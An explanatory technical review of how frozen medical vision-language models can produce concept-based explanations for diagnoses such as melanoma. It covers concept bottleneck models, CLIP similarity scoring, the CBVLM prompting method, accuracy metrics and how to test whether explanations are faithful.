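# Concept-based explanations from medical vision-language models without retraining, and how to test whether they are faithful

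## What a concept-based explanation is and what would make it faithful

A concept-based explanation accounts for a computer's diagnosis of a medical image by listing concepts, which are findings that a clinician can name and check in the image. For example, given a dermoscopic image (a magnified photograph of a pigmented skin lesion), a system might report an atypical pigment network, irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, a blue-whitish veil and regression structures, and then give the diagnosis "melanoma".

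Dermatologists have working definitions for all five. *Dermoscopy of early melanomas* (Tognetti, Cartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes an atypical network as one whose lines vary in colour, thickness and spacing, and the veil as an irregular blue blotch under a whitish, ground-glass haze. Clinicians also have rules for judging from such findings whether a lesion is suspicious. *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* (Kato, Horimoto and colleagues, 2019) sets out the seven-point checklist. It gives two points each for an atypical network, a blue-whitish veil and atypical blood vessels, and one point each for irregular dots or globules, irregular streaks, irregular blotches and regression structures. A lesion with three or more points is suspicious, and the lesion above scores seven.

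Real melanomas seldom show all five findings. When 106 experienced dermoscopists judged 268 early melanomas that were hard to tell from atypical moles, they reported an atypical network in about 77% of their evaluations and a veil in only about 38%. A system that listed all five findings for every melanoma would sound like a textbook but would often be wrong about the specific image.

A large vision-language model (LVLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text in reply, can produce such a list on request. Developers usually build one by visual instruction tuning, which *Instruction-Free Tuning of Large Vision Language Models for Medical Instruction Following* (2026) describes as fine-tuning on triplets of an image, an instruction and the desired output. The user can then ask in plain words whether a veil is present.

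A contrastive vision-language model such as CLIP has an image encoder V and a text encoder T, which turn their inputs into vectors, and it does not generate text. Training moves the vectors of an image and its own caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart; *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) does this with medical images and reports. For an image x and a phrase c, the model outputs a single similarity score, sim(V(x), T(c)), often the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025) compute these scores for a list of dermoscopic phrases, use a threshold to decide which concepts count as present, and give the resulting words to a language model for the diagnosis. The developer sets this threshold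 when using a contrastive model, whereas the cut-off between "present" and "absent" in an LVLM is internal to the model.

### The concept bottleneck model and its costs

Diagnosing from named findings predates LVLMs. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) set out the version of the idea that most later work starts from. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two trained parts. The function g maps the image x to a vector of concept scores, ĉ = g(x), with one entry per concept. The function f maps those scores to the diagnosis, ŷ = f(ĉ). Since f has no other input, the whole model is ŷ = f(g(x)), and the image can affect the diagnosis only through ĉ.

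Koh and colleagues tried this on knee X-rays, using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, to predict a four-level arthritis grade. A CBM with both parts trained together had a root mean square error of 0.418, against 0.441 for an ordinary network that went straight from pixels to grade, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. On a task of telling 200 bird species apart, the CBM did worse, with an error rate of 19.9% against 17.5% for the ordinary network.

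The bottleneck also makes intervention possible. A radiologist who decides that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite that entry of ĉ and recompute the grade. Correcting two concepts per X-ray in this way reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. If a network instead predicts concepts and diagnosis separately from the same image, overwriting the concepts does not change the diagnosis. If f receives both the image and the concepts, overwriting a concept has some effect, but f may still use evidence of the rejected finding directly from the image.

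The main drawback of a CBM is the labelling it requires. Every training example is a triple of image, concepts and diagnosis, so someone with clinical expertise has to mark each concept on each training image. New images at test time need no concept labels. The concept list is also fixed once training ends, and adding a concept means retraining the model. For example, a CBM whose bottleneck consisted of the five findings above would have no concept for blood vessels. Kato and colleagues note that atypical vessels are frequently the only clue in amelanotic melanoma, which has little or no pigment. To cover those tumours, the developer would have to label vessels throughout the training set and train again. The labelling burden may be partly offset by a need for fewer training images. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that a CBM trained on about a quarter of the data did as well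 as the ordinary network trained on all of it.

Prompting an LVLM for its findings avoids the retraining, and its advocates call the approach training-free. The term means only that the model's weights stay fixed. *CBVLM* (Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2025) still uses a concept list with a written description of each entry, a pool of labelled images that supplies demonstrations (solved examples placed in the prompt), and a separate image encoder that picks the demonstrations most similar to the new case. The components may also have been trained on medical images beforehand. In the two-step study of dermoscopic phrases, other groups had already fine-tuned the best-performing contrastive models on skin images.

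The approach is still attractive because detailed concept labels are scarce. In *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations*, Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues (2026) give this scarcity as their reason for testing whether four frozen models could name the contents of marked image regions. The models named whole objects correctly in 62% to 88% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. That may be accurate enough for draft labels, but hardly for a reference standard.

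### Plausible and faithful

A model may list findings next to a diagnosis without having used them to reach it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the reader acts on a false belief about how the system works. Their example is a judge who relies on a predicted risk of reoffending, but a surgeon who relies on a veil listed in an explanation is in much the same position.

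Jacovi and Goldberg construct a case in which users could not notice that explanations are unfaithful. A system highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon trust the highlighted content words, which look better, and make better decisions, although none of the highlights reflect how the system reached its answer.

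Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations in dermatologists' own terms raised clinicians' trust and confidence. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, and the explanations raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over AI support without explanations. These results are good reasons to want such explanations, and they are evidence that the explanations are useful and plausible. However, a system with unfaithful explanations could produce the same results.

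Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that human ratings of an explanation cannot test its faithfulness, because the raters do not know how the model works either. Comparison with expert labels cannot test it either. Suppose a model calls a harmless mole a melanoma because it wrongly detected a veil. An explanation that lists the veil is faithful, but a dermatologist will mark it wrong. Concept accuracy, the rate at which stated findings match the experts' labels, is therefore useful to know but does not measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that a designer's claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs checking like any other claim, which would apply to CBMs.

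The check must be one that an explanation can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets this condition and cites the well-known failure of some explanation methods that give the same output even after a researcher replaces the model's weights with random numbers, which means the output cannot be about the model. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and want to know how far, and on which inputs, an explanation can be relied on. A diagnostic system's explanations might be fairly faithful about veils but poor on streaks, or faithful in clear cases but unreliable in borderline ones.

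### Three questions about one explanation

An explanation that lists findings (the concepts) and then gives a diagnosis is faithful if the diagnosis depends on the stated concepts, the concepts depend on the image, and the concepts correspond to something in the model's internal computation.

Concept grounding is the dependence of the diagnosis on the concepts, and visual grounding is the dependence of a concept on the part of the image that shows it. Papers often write "grounded" without saying which they mean. Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues use it to say that CBVLM's diagnoses are grounded in the predicted concepts, while *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, discussed below, uses it for reliance on the image. In computer vision, "visual grounding" also has a narrower meaning, the task of matching a phrase to a region of a picture, as in *Connecting the Dots* (2025). Success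 at that task does not establish visual grounding as defined here, because a model may draw a correct box around a veil when asked to and still have written "veil" for some other reason.

An invented case shows how concept grounding can hold while visual grounding fails. A hospital photographs suspicious lesions in its melanoma clinic, where nurses circle them in purple ink, and photographs ordinary moles elsewhere, without ink. System A writes a list of findings from the image and passes only that list to a language model, which gives the diagnosis. When a tester deletes the veil and the atypical network from the list, the diagnosis changes from melanoma to nevus, a benign mole, so concept grounding holds. The tester then blanks out the lesion but leaves the ink, and the list still includes a veil. Visual grounding therefore fails, and a doctor who reads only the list cannot tell.

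System B feeds the image to the model at both steps. When the tester paints over the veil, the veil disappears from the list, as it should. But editing the list never changes the diagnosis, because the model derives it directly from the image. System B therefore has visual grounding but not concept grounding, although both systems may have printed the same five findings and diagnosis for the original photograph.

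A system could pass both of the tester's checks and still contain nothing that corresponds to a veil. For example, a single internal signal for "dark, disordered lesion" might trigger all five phrases. Painting over the veil would weaken that signal and remove the word, and the diagnosis would still follow the list. Only examining the model's activations could show that it does not distinguish a veil from irregular streaks.

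System A resembles a real kind of model, the CBM. A CBM has concept grounding by construction, in the sense that its diagnosis depends on the concept scores, though those scores may also carry other information, known as leakage. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) examined where in the image a CBM's concepts came from, using saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on an output. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. They caution that saliency methods may be poorly suited to this use, so their result raises a strong doubt about visual grounding but doesn't settle the question. High concept accuracy would not remove the doubt, because a model can score well on concepts through spurious cues if the validation images share them, as Koh and colleagues concede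 in a footnote. In the invented hospital, every inked photograph would count towards the model's concept accuracy.

Diagnostic accuracy is also not a safe stand-in for faithfulness. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) tested models on 100 items from each of four sets of medical image questions. One model, fine-tuned with images by reinforcement learning, was most accurate when the prompts contained no image.

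### Balanced accuracy and F1

Most results in this field are balanced accuracy or F1 scores, because plain accuracy is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. For example, the test set of Derm7pt, a public dermoscopy dataset, contains 101 melanomas and 219 nevi. A program that labeled every image a nevus would be right 68% of the time but miss every melanoma. The table below gives invented results for a more useful model on the same 320 images.

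| True diagnosis | Model output: melanoma | Model output: nevus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80 | 21 | 101 |
| Nevus | 40 | 179 | 219 |

The model correctly identifies 80 of 101 melanomas, a sensitivity of 79.2%, and 179 of 219 nevi, a specificity of 81.7%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, 80.5%. The always-nevus program has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. With five classes, balanced accuracy is the mean of the percentages correctly identified in each class, and guessing scores 20%.

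F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of positive outputs that are correct. Here precision is 80 out of 120, or 66.7%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which simplifies to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the melanomas found, FP the nevi called melanoma and FN the melanomas missed. The result is 160/221, or 72.4%. If nevus is the positive class instead, F1 is 85.4%. The plain average of the two is 78.9%, and an average weighted by class size is 81.3%. One model thus has four defensible F1 scores, and an F1 reported without its averaging rule is hard to compare with another.

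The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues compare CBVLM with CLAT, a trained concept-based model for retinal diagnosis, on DDR, a set of retinal photographs with five grades of diabetic eye disease. CBVLM has the higher F1 (84.4% to 72.8%), but CLAT has the higher balanced accuracy (78.9% to 66.7%). This may be because nearly half of the 1,500 images show no disease. A model that does well on that large group and badly on the rarer grades can keep a high weighted F1, but its balanced accuracy will suffer because that measure counts every grade equally.

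Balanced accuracy also shows that the standard CBM in the same comparison was a weak baseline on two datasets. It scored 23.6% on DDR, where guessing scores 20%, and 49.97% on SkinCon, a two-class skin dataset where guessing scores 50%. CBVLM's large margins on these datasets are therefore over a model that had learned almost nothing about the diagnosis.

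## Getting a frozen model to say which concepts an image shows

A developer can get a list of findings from a frozen model in two ways. A contrastive model can score how well the image matches a phrase such as "blue-whitish veil", or an LVLM can answer a multiple-choice question about whether a veil is present. Either method replaces the concept predictor g in a CBM. The methods differ in what the developer must supply and how they fail.

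### Scoring phrases against the image

Patrício, Teixeira and Neves used the first approach on dermoscopic images, then gave a language model the names of the concepts that scored above a threshold. The two steps together took under three seconds. Adding concepts to the list takes little extra computation because the image needs encoding only once.

They tried five contrastive models: the general-purpose CLIP, the biomedical BiomedCLIP, and three models fine-tuned on skin images (MONET, CBI-VLM and ExpLICD). The first four used MONET's list of concepts. ExpLICD used its own list, which experts or a language model had compiled before ExpLICD was trained.

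The wording of a concept list affects what a clinician can check. In Patrício, Teixeira and Neves's example prompt, a single ExpLICD phrase covers an atypical pigment network, irregular streaks and a blue-whitish veil. A dermatologist who sees streaks but no veil can neither accept nor reject that phrase. The phrase also describes a textbook melanoma, so choosing between it and its benign counterpart is close to choosing the diagnosis.

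Their study reports diagnostic accuracy but not concept accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the listed findings were right. When they replaced MONET's concepts with the datasets' own labels, diagnosis improved on all three datasets. This suggests that many of MONET's concepts were wrong, although the replacement also changed the vocabulary. They also don't give a value for the threshold. A similarity of 0.25 can't be interpreted on its own, so a developer needs some labelled images to choose a sensible cut-off for each concept.

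### Why a high score may not mean that the finding is there

*Local–Global Aware Concept Bottleneck Models for Interpretable Image Classification* (Liu, Lin and Tang, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two photographs of birds and four phrases: black head, white head, red wings and gray wings. None of the phrases that fitted a bird scored above 0.3 with CLIP, and the phrases that did not fit scored about as high, so no threshold separates concepts that are present from those that are absent very well.

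Some developers multiply the similarities by 100 and apply the softmax function, which converts them into shares that add up to one, so a larger share for one concept leaves less for the others. Suppose a lesion has both a veil and irregular streaks, with similarities of 0.28 and 0.25. The ratio of their shares is e^(28−25), or about 20 to 1, so the veil receives 95% and the streaks 5%. Softmax suits matching an image to one caption out of many, which is how CLIP learns, but a lesion can show several findings at once.

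CLIP can also give a concept a high score when the concept is not visible in the image. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups of photographs for each concept: images of a class that normally has the concept, with the concept visible; images of the same class with the concept out of view; and images of a class that never has it. If the concept were a bird's tail, for example, the second group would be birds whose tails are outside the frame. The second group scored like the first, whereas it would have scored like the third if CLIP's score reflected what is visible.

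| Image set | Concept visible | Same class, not visible | Other class | AUC, raw score | AUC, refined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (monuments) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.550 | 0.587 |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.485 | 0.533 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.495 | 0.596 |

The first three columns of numbers are mean CLIP scores. In 40% to 50% of the comparisons, the images without the visible concept had the higher average. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than one of the same class without it. Chance is 0.5, and the AUC for the raw scores is close to that. The photographs may be part of the problem, since Kazmierczak and colleagues note that the images with a missing part include more close-ups, which raise the score.

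The medical equivalent would be a high score for "veil" because the lesion looks like a melanoma in general. The list of findings would then restate the model's overall impression, and it would look most convincing on typical cases. These experiments used everyday photographs and the general-purpose CLIP, so they do not show how large the effect is for a dermatology model.

### Tying a score to a region of the image

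Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a correction called CHILI, which needs no training of the model. CLIP's image encoder cuts the picture into patches and processes them through layers, each with several attention heads that pass information between patches. The final image vector is a sum of contributions from individual patches and heads, plus some remaining terms. Since the concept score is a dot product with the text vector, it splits up in the same way:

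S(I, T) = Σ A(i, l, h) + ε,

where A(i, l, h) is the contribution of patch i through head h in layer l for the phrase T, and ε collects the rest. Each head thus has its own map of where in the image its share of the score comes from.

CHILI compares these maps with hand-drawn outlines of the concept on a set of training images. It measures agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area they cover. A head's weight is the average of 1 − e^(−α·IoU), where α is a constant, so heads whose maps tend to overlap more with the outlines count for more. After a filter removes isolated spikes from the maps, the weighted sum is the new concept score, which excludes the contribution from the surroundings.

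The refined scores in the table are better on all three sets but still poor. An AUC of 0.596 means that an image without the concept scores higher than an image with it about four times out of ten. A CBM built on the refined scores lost less than one percentage point of classification accuracy on each set. The main drawback of the correction is that it needs outlines. A dermatologist takes longer to draw the border of every veil than to tick a box for it, and the reason for using a frozen model was to avoid ticking boxes.

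Liu and colleagues instead work from CLIP's own attention weights. They score concepts from the image patches, use the weights to lower the scores of concepts that are not in the image, and then combine local and whole-image evidence so that concepts describing the whole object are not lost. For groups of similar concepts, they use Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes, and keep the best match in each group. These steps require no training, but the final step from concepts to class labels does. They give medical imaging as a motivation, but all six of their test sets contain everyday images such as birds, flowers and food. Grounding DINO may well fail to find medical concepts such as regression structures.

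The alternative is to train the model to link regions to concepts. *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training* (Nie, He and colleagues, 2025) trains a contrastive model, ConceptCLIP, on 23 million images from biomedical articles. Software extracted medical terms from each caption and linked them to a standard vocabulary, so no clinician had to mark the images. One part of the training objective matches the whole image to its caption, as in CLIP, and another matches regions of the image to individual terms.

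Nie and colleagues tested how well the finished model could label concepts in skin images, pathology slides, breast ultrasound and chest CT without further training. On average it did 10.4% better than BiomedCLIP and 10.9% better than PMC-CLIP, another biomedical model. These gains are relative, so a score of 60 would rise to about 66. Switching off the regional comparison at test time made the results worse, which is some evidence that regions matter for medical concepts too. A hospital could use ConceptCLIP with its weights fixed, like MONET or ExpLICD, but its developers first had to do a very large training run.

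Medical training does not guarantee better concept scores. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* compares concept detection in breast ultrasound and mammography, and a CLIP model trained on general web images did better overall than BiomedCLIP. The general CLIP model was weaker on findings that depend on the physics of the scan, such as how strongly tissue reflects ultrasound, or calcifications in a mammogram. A model trained directly on concept labels did best. For the ultrasound labels, a radiologist annotated 15 findings on each lesion.

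### Asking an LVLM one question per concept

In CBVLM, Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues ask an LVLM a separate multiple-choice question about each concept. The prompt for a blue-whitish veil has four parts.

| Part | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A veil is an opaque, bluish-white area that makes the lesion look hazy | ChatGPT |
| Demonstrations | Up to four similar images, each with the same question and its correct answer | Labelled training images |
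| Question | In the new image, the veil is A) present or B) absent | Fixed template |
| Format | Choose one option and add nothing | Fixed template |

The prompt asks a yes/no question about most concepts. For pigment network, streaks, and dots and globules, it offers three options, for example absent, typical or atypical. The printed example for pigment network lists the options in a different order in the demonstration than in the question, so a model that copied the letter from the demonstration would choose a different option from the one shown there.

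The descriptions came from ChatGPT, which was asked which phrases, according to the published literature, best describe an image that contains the concept. This saves an expert's time and gives the model the meaning of each term in this setting, but a clinician should still read the descriptions before use. Some of those for SkinCon, a set of skin photographs that the model has to classify as benign or malignant, mention the disease. The description of black areas refers to melanoma, and that of friable skin, which breaks or bleeds easily, refers to malignancies. A model that detects signs of cancer in an image may therefore output "present" for the concept because of those signs. Descriptions limited to colour, shape and texture would avoid this.

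Retrieval-based in-context examples selection (RICES) chooses the demonstrations. A separate image encoder φ turns the new image x₀ and every labelled training image xᵢ into vectors, and RICES picks the N training images with the highest cosine similarity between φ(x₀) and φ(xᵢ). For a new lesion, the prompt might contain the four training lesions that look most like it, each with its correct answer for the veil. The question about streaks would use the same four lesions with their answers for streaks.

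Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues compared ways of choosing a single demonstration. Similar images worked better than random ones for most of the LVLMs, especially the medical LVLMs, but random images sometimes worked better for OpenFlamingo and MiniCPM-V. They also compared each LVLM's own image encoder with MedImageInsight, an encoder trained on several kinds of medical image. MedImageInsight gave the best result on every dataset, and they used it from then on. They say they were looking for the best single configuration, not the best average, so a developer with a different LVLM should repeat the comparison.

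### Turning the reply into a concept value

An LVLM generates text, which a program has to convert into "present" or "absent". One option is to choose the letter to which the model gives the higher probability as the first word of its reply. Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues decided against this because earlier research had found that these probabilities often disagree with the answer the model then writes.

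They search the reply for a letter followed by a closing bracket, such as "B)". They chose the bracket over a full stop because "B)" is less likely to appear by chance mid-sentence. If the search finds nothing, a second language model, Mistral-7B, receives the reply and the list of options, but not the image, and picks the option that fits or returns "unknown". If the LVLM described only a hazy blue area and Mistral matches this to the veil option, the recorded concept is partly Mistral's interpretation.

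Replies that neither step can resolve count as unknown, and the study reports their share separately. They were common with SkinGPT-4, which often described the image instead of choosing an option. LLaVA-Med also had trouble, mostly with more than one demonstration, possibly because it was not trained on prompts that mix several images with text. The share of unknowns matters as well as accuracy when comparing LVLMs for this job, because the diagnostic step cannot use a finding without a value.

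### How well the concepts match the labels

The experiments covered twelve LVLMs, eight general and four medical, each with 0, 1, 2 and 4 demonstrations, on four datasets: Derm7pt and SkinCon for skin, CORDA for chest X-rays of suspected COVID-19, and DDR for the retina. The table compares concept detection by the best CBVLM configuration on each dataset with that of the two trained models, the CBM and CLAT. Each cell gives balanced accuracy followed by F1, both averaged over the concepts.

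| Dataset | Concepts | Test images | CBM | CLAT | CBVLM | LVLM and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 5 | 320 | 75.68 / 67.11 | 66.69 / 54.76 | 70.21 / 59.55 | CheXagent, 4 |
| SkinCon | 22 | 554 | 72.81 / 56.33 | 62.64 / 45.52 | 79.78 / 57.91 | OpenFlamingo, 4 |
| CORDA | 11 | 392 | 76.20 / 61.92 | 70.76 / 53.06 | 81.38 / 64.33 | CheXagent, 2 |
| DDR | 4 | 404 | 59.05 / 39.06 | 76.64 / 64.53 | 82.69 / 75.73 | Idefics3, 4 |

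CBVLM beats the CBM on three datasets without any training, a strong result for models of about 8 billion parameters. However, its largest margin, 24 points on DDR, is over a CBM that did little better than guessing, and its margin over CLAT is 6 points. The many healthy retinas in DDR presumably show none of the four lesions, so a model can get many concept answers right by recognising a healthy retina.

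The four rows are also the best of up to 48 combinations of model and number of demonstrations, selected on the same test images used to score them. This makes the scores somewhat too high, and a developer who picks one LVLM in advance should expect lower scores.

On Derm7pt, the CBM is more than 5 points ahead. Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues suggest that three-option concepts are harder for an LVLM than yes/no questions. The CBM treated each option as a separate yes/no concept, so it had 11 concepts instead of 5. Guessing scores 50% on a yes/no question but 33% on a three-option question, which makes the gap hard to interpret exactly. Derm7pt is the dataset with the dermoscopic findings that a melanoma explanation would use, and 70% is a weak basis for that explanation.

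Going from zero to four demonstrations improved concept detection by over 15% for CheXagent, LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and SkinGPT-4. Without demonstrations, the general LVLMs did better than the medical ones on all four datasets. The medical models outperformed the general ones with one or two demonstrations but tended to fall behind again with four, perhaps because they handle long prompts containing several images less well.

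CheXagent works best on dermoscopic images, which is odd because it is a model for chest X-rays. It may have learned something general about medical images, or it may rely heavily on the demonstrations and partly copy the labels of lesions that MedImageInsight has already identified as similar. A simple baseline that takes the majority label among the retrieved images, without the LVLM, would help test this. The study does not include one, so the concept scores can only be attributed to the encoder, the labelled images and the LVLM together.

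The CORDA scores have a different weakness, because the concept labels came from a network trained on CheXpert, another collection of chest X-rays, rather than from radiologists looking at the CORDA images. The balanced accuracy of 81.38% therefore measures agreement with that network. If the network regularly mistakes a skin fold for a pneumothorax, the demonstrations will contain the same mistake, and an LVLM that follows them will score higher for repeating it.

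### Rare findings

Balanced accuracy can hide poor performance on rare concepts. On SkinCon, CBVLM leads the CBM by 7 points in balanced accuracy but by less than 2 in F1. For example, suppose a finding is present in 50 of 1,000 images, and a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 80% each. It finds 40 of the 50 cases but also reports the finding in 190 images that do not have it. Balanced accuracy is 80%, but F1 is 29% because only 40 of the 230 positive reports, about one in six, are correct.

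Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues found that rare concepts were the hardest to detect. Only four images in CORDA fall into the category for miscellaneous abnormalities of the pleura (the lining of the lungs), and no LVLM detected it correctly. Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and lung lesions were also difficult. The researchers had already removed 26 of SkinCon's 48 annotated concepts because each appeared in fewer than 50 images, so the published average describes the more common findings.

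Retrieval may add to the problem. If 5% of the labelled images show a finding, four demonstrations drawn at random would all lack it 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Choosing similar images helps only if the finding affects how similar the encoder's vectors are, and a small ulcer may hardly change the vector for a whole photograph. A developer could reserve one demonstration for a positive case. In the one-demonstration experiments, showing one random example of each class instead of a single random example slightly reduced performance for most models, so this would need testing on rare concepts.

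### The cost of separate yes/no questions

Asking about each concept separately keeps the prompts short and the answers easy to parse, but the number of queries grows with the number of concepts. The SkinCon test set requires 12,188 queries (554 images × 22 concepts) before any diagnosis. Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues call this the main drawback of CBVLM and suggest asking only about the most informative concepts.

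Separate questions can also produce contradictory answers. Consolidation, in which fluid or cells fill the air spaces of the lung, is one cause of lung opacity, and CORDA has both as concepts. An LVLM could output "present" for consolidation and "absent" for opacity on the same X-ray. A program could check for such pairs and send them to a radiologist.

The answers also come without probabilities. When a CBM gives a veil a probability of 0.45, the number shows that the prediction is uncertain, and a clinic that wants to miss as few melanomas as possible can lower the cut-off to 0.3. Similarity scores allow the same adjustment until a threshold turns them into words. CBVLM records only "present" or "absent", so a borderline veil looks the same as an obvious one. Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues propose asking the LVLM for a confidence score as well, but they have not tried it, and the score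 would have to be checked separately against the labels.

### The labelled images behind "four examples"

A CBVLM prompt contains at most four demonstrations, but RICES selects them separately for each new image from a labelled pool. In the main experiments, the pool was the whole training set: 346 images for Derm7pt, 2,582 for SkinCon, 967 for CORDA and 817 for DDR. With 22 concepts per image, the SkinCon pool holds almost 57,000 concept labels, the same annotation that the CBM needed.

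To find out how much of the pool was necessary, Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues reduced it in steps and averaged three runs at each size. They used CheXagent with four demonstrations on Derm7pt and OpenFlamingo with two on the other datasets. With 10% of the images in each class, CBVLM still detected concepts better than the CBM on SkinCon, CORDA and DDR. On Derm7pt it did worse than the CBM, as it had with the full pool, but reducing the pool lowered its performance by almost nothing. Going from no pool to a 10% pool raised balanced accuracy by up to 20%.

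This is the best evidence that the method reduces labelling. Ten percent is about 35 images for Derm7pt and 258 for SkinCon, which a dermatologist could annotate in days. The saving is smaller for rare concepts, because a finding present in 2% of images would appear in only about five of those 258.

Adding a concept later also takes less work than with a CBM, but it still takes some. To cover atypical blood vessels, a developer using similarity scores writes a new phrase and sets a threshold. With CBVLM, the developer writes a description and a question, and if the prompt includes demonstrations, someone has to annotate every image in the pool for atypical vessels.

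### Newer models

All twelve LVLMs in CBVLM date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of the method's limits. Better models may need fewer demonstrations or handle three-option questions more easily, but a model's fluent use of clinical terms is not evidence of either ability.

*Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* includes two frozen models from 2025, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and MedGemma-4B, which were given breast images and a summary of the reporting guideline. A radiologist rated their explanations on 20 cases, and both models scored 100% for interpreting each concept correctly, on ultrasound and on mammography. But MedGemma-4B detected 35% of the cancers on ultrasound and 45% on mammography, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected 30% and 42%. The researchers suspect that such models name the findings that give the simplest explanation, even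 when the image does not support them. The radiologist rated whether a model correctly interpreted what a finding means for the diagnosis, and a model can do that for a spiculated margin (one with spikes radiating from the mass) that is not in the image. To check whether the findings a newer LVLM names are in the image, a developer would have to ask about each one separately and compare the answers with a radiologist's labels, as in CBVLM's first stage.

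## Getting a diagnosis out of the stated concepts

Once a system has a list of findings, it needs a step that turns them into a diagnosis. In a CBM, this step is the function f. With frozen models, developers have used a small linear classifier, a language model that reads the findings as text, and an LVLM that reads the findings and may also receive the image again. If the LVLM receives the image, its diagnosis does not have to depend on the findings.

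### What the final step receives

A linear classifier multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the results. For melanoma against nevus, the total is

s = b + Σ wⱼĉⱼ,

where ĉⱼ is the score for concept j, wⱼ is its weight and b is a constant. A total above zero means melanoma. Suppose b is −2, a veil has a weight of 1.5 and irregular streaks have a weight of 1. A lesion with both findings totals 0.5 and counts as a melanoma, but without the streaks it totals −0.5 and counts as a nevus. A dermatologist can check this sum and object to a weight. The weights come from images with known diagnoses, so this step needs training, though much less than a whole CBM. Patrício, Teixeira and Neves use a frozen contrastive model followed by such a classifier as one of their baselines.

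The two-step method gives the names of the detected concepts to a language model and asks for the diagnosis. It needs no training because the language model has already learned from text that a veil suggests melanoma, but the method has no weights that a dermatologist could inspect. If the prompt has no demonstrations, only the list of concepts changes from one lesion to the next, so two lesions with the same list get the same diagnosis, provided the model always outputs its most probable answer. Derm7pt's five concepts allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 lists, so a developer could get a diagnosis for every list and give a dermatologist the complete table. DDR's four concepts allow only 16 lists, while SkinCon's 22 allow over four million.

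CBVLM uses the LVLM again for the diagnosis. Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues write this stage as

p(answer | image tokens, prompt tokens, concept tokens),

where tokens are the small units into which the model splits its input. They explain that the LVLM considers the image and the question and also takes the concepts into account. A model with these inputs can ignore the concepts and diagnose directly from the image, like System B in the invented hospital.

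| Final step | Input for a new image | Does it need training? | Can it bypass the concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Concept scores | Yes, for the weights | No |
| Language model without demonstrations | Concept names | No | No |
| LVLM, following CBVLM's formula | Concept names and the image | No | Yes |

The prompts printed for CBVLM do not match its formula. Each concept prompt has a placeholder for the image, but the diagnosis prompts for all four datasets have none and ask only which diagnosis goes with the listed concepts. On their project page, Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues describe how the predicted concepts enter the diagnosis prompt, but not whether the image does. If the image is absent, CBVLM's second stage is the two-step method with an LVLM in place of the language model. Anyone reusing the released code should check which inputs the diagnosis call receives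 before claiming that its diagnoses depend on the concepts.

### What it costs to leave the image out

A short list of findings leaves out much of what is in the image, so developers have a reason to keep the image in the last step. Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026), in *Relational Bottleneck Models*, measured this loss on frozen general-purpose LVLMs. In ordinary chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning and then answers with the image still in its input. They object that nothing forces the answer to follow from the reasoning, and they cite earlier work in which LVLMs often attended to the image and made little use of the reasoning.

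The LVLM-CBM baseline lists up to ten concepts from the image and then answers from the list alone. On GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 60.7% of the time when it answered directly and 46.7% when it answered from its own list. A similar gap remained with the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 61.8% and 49.2%.

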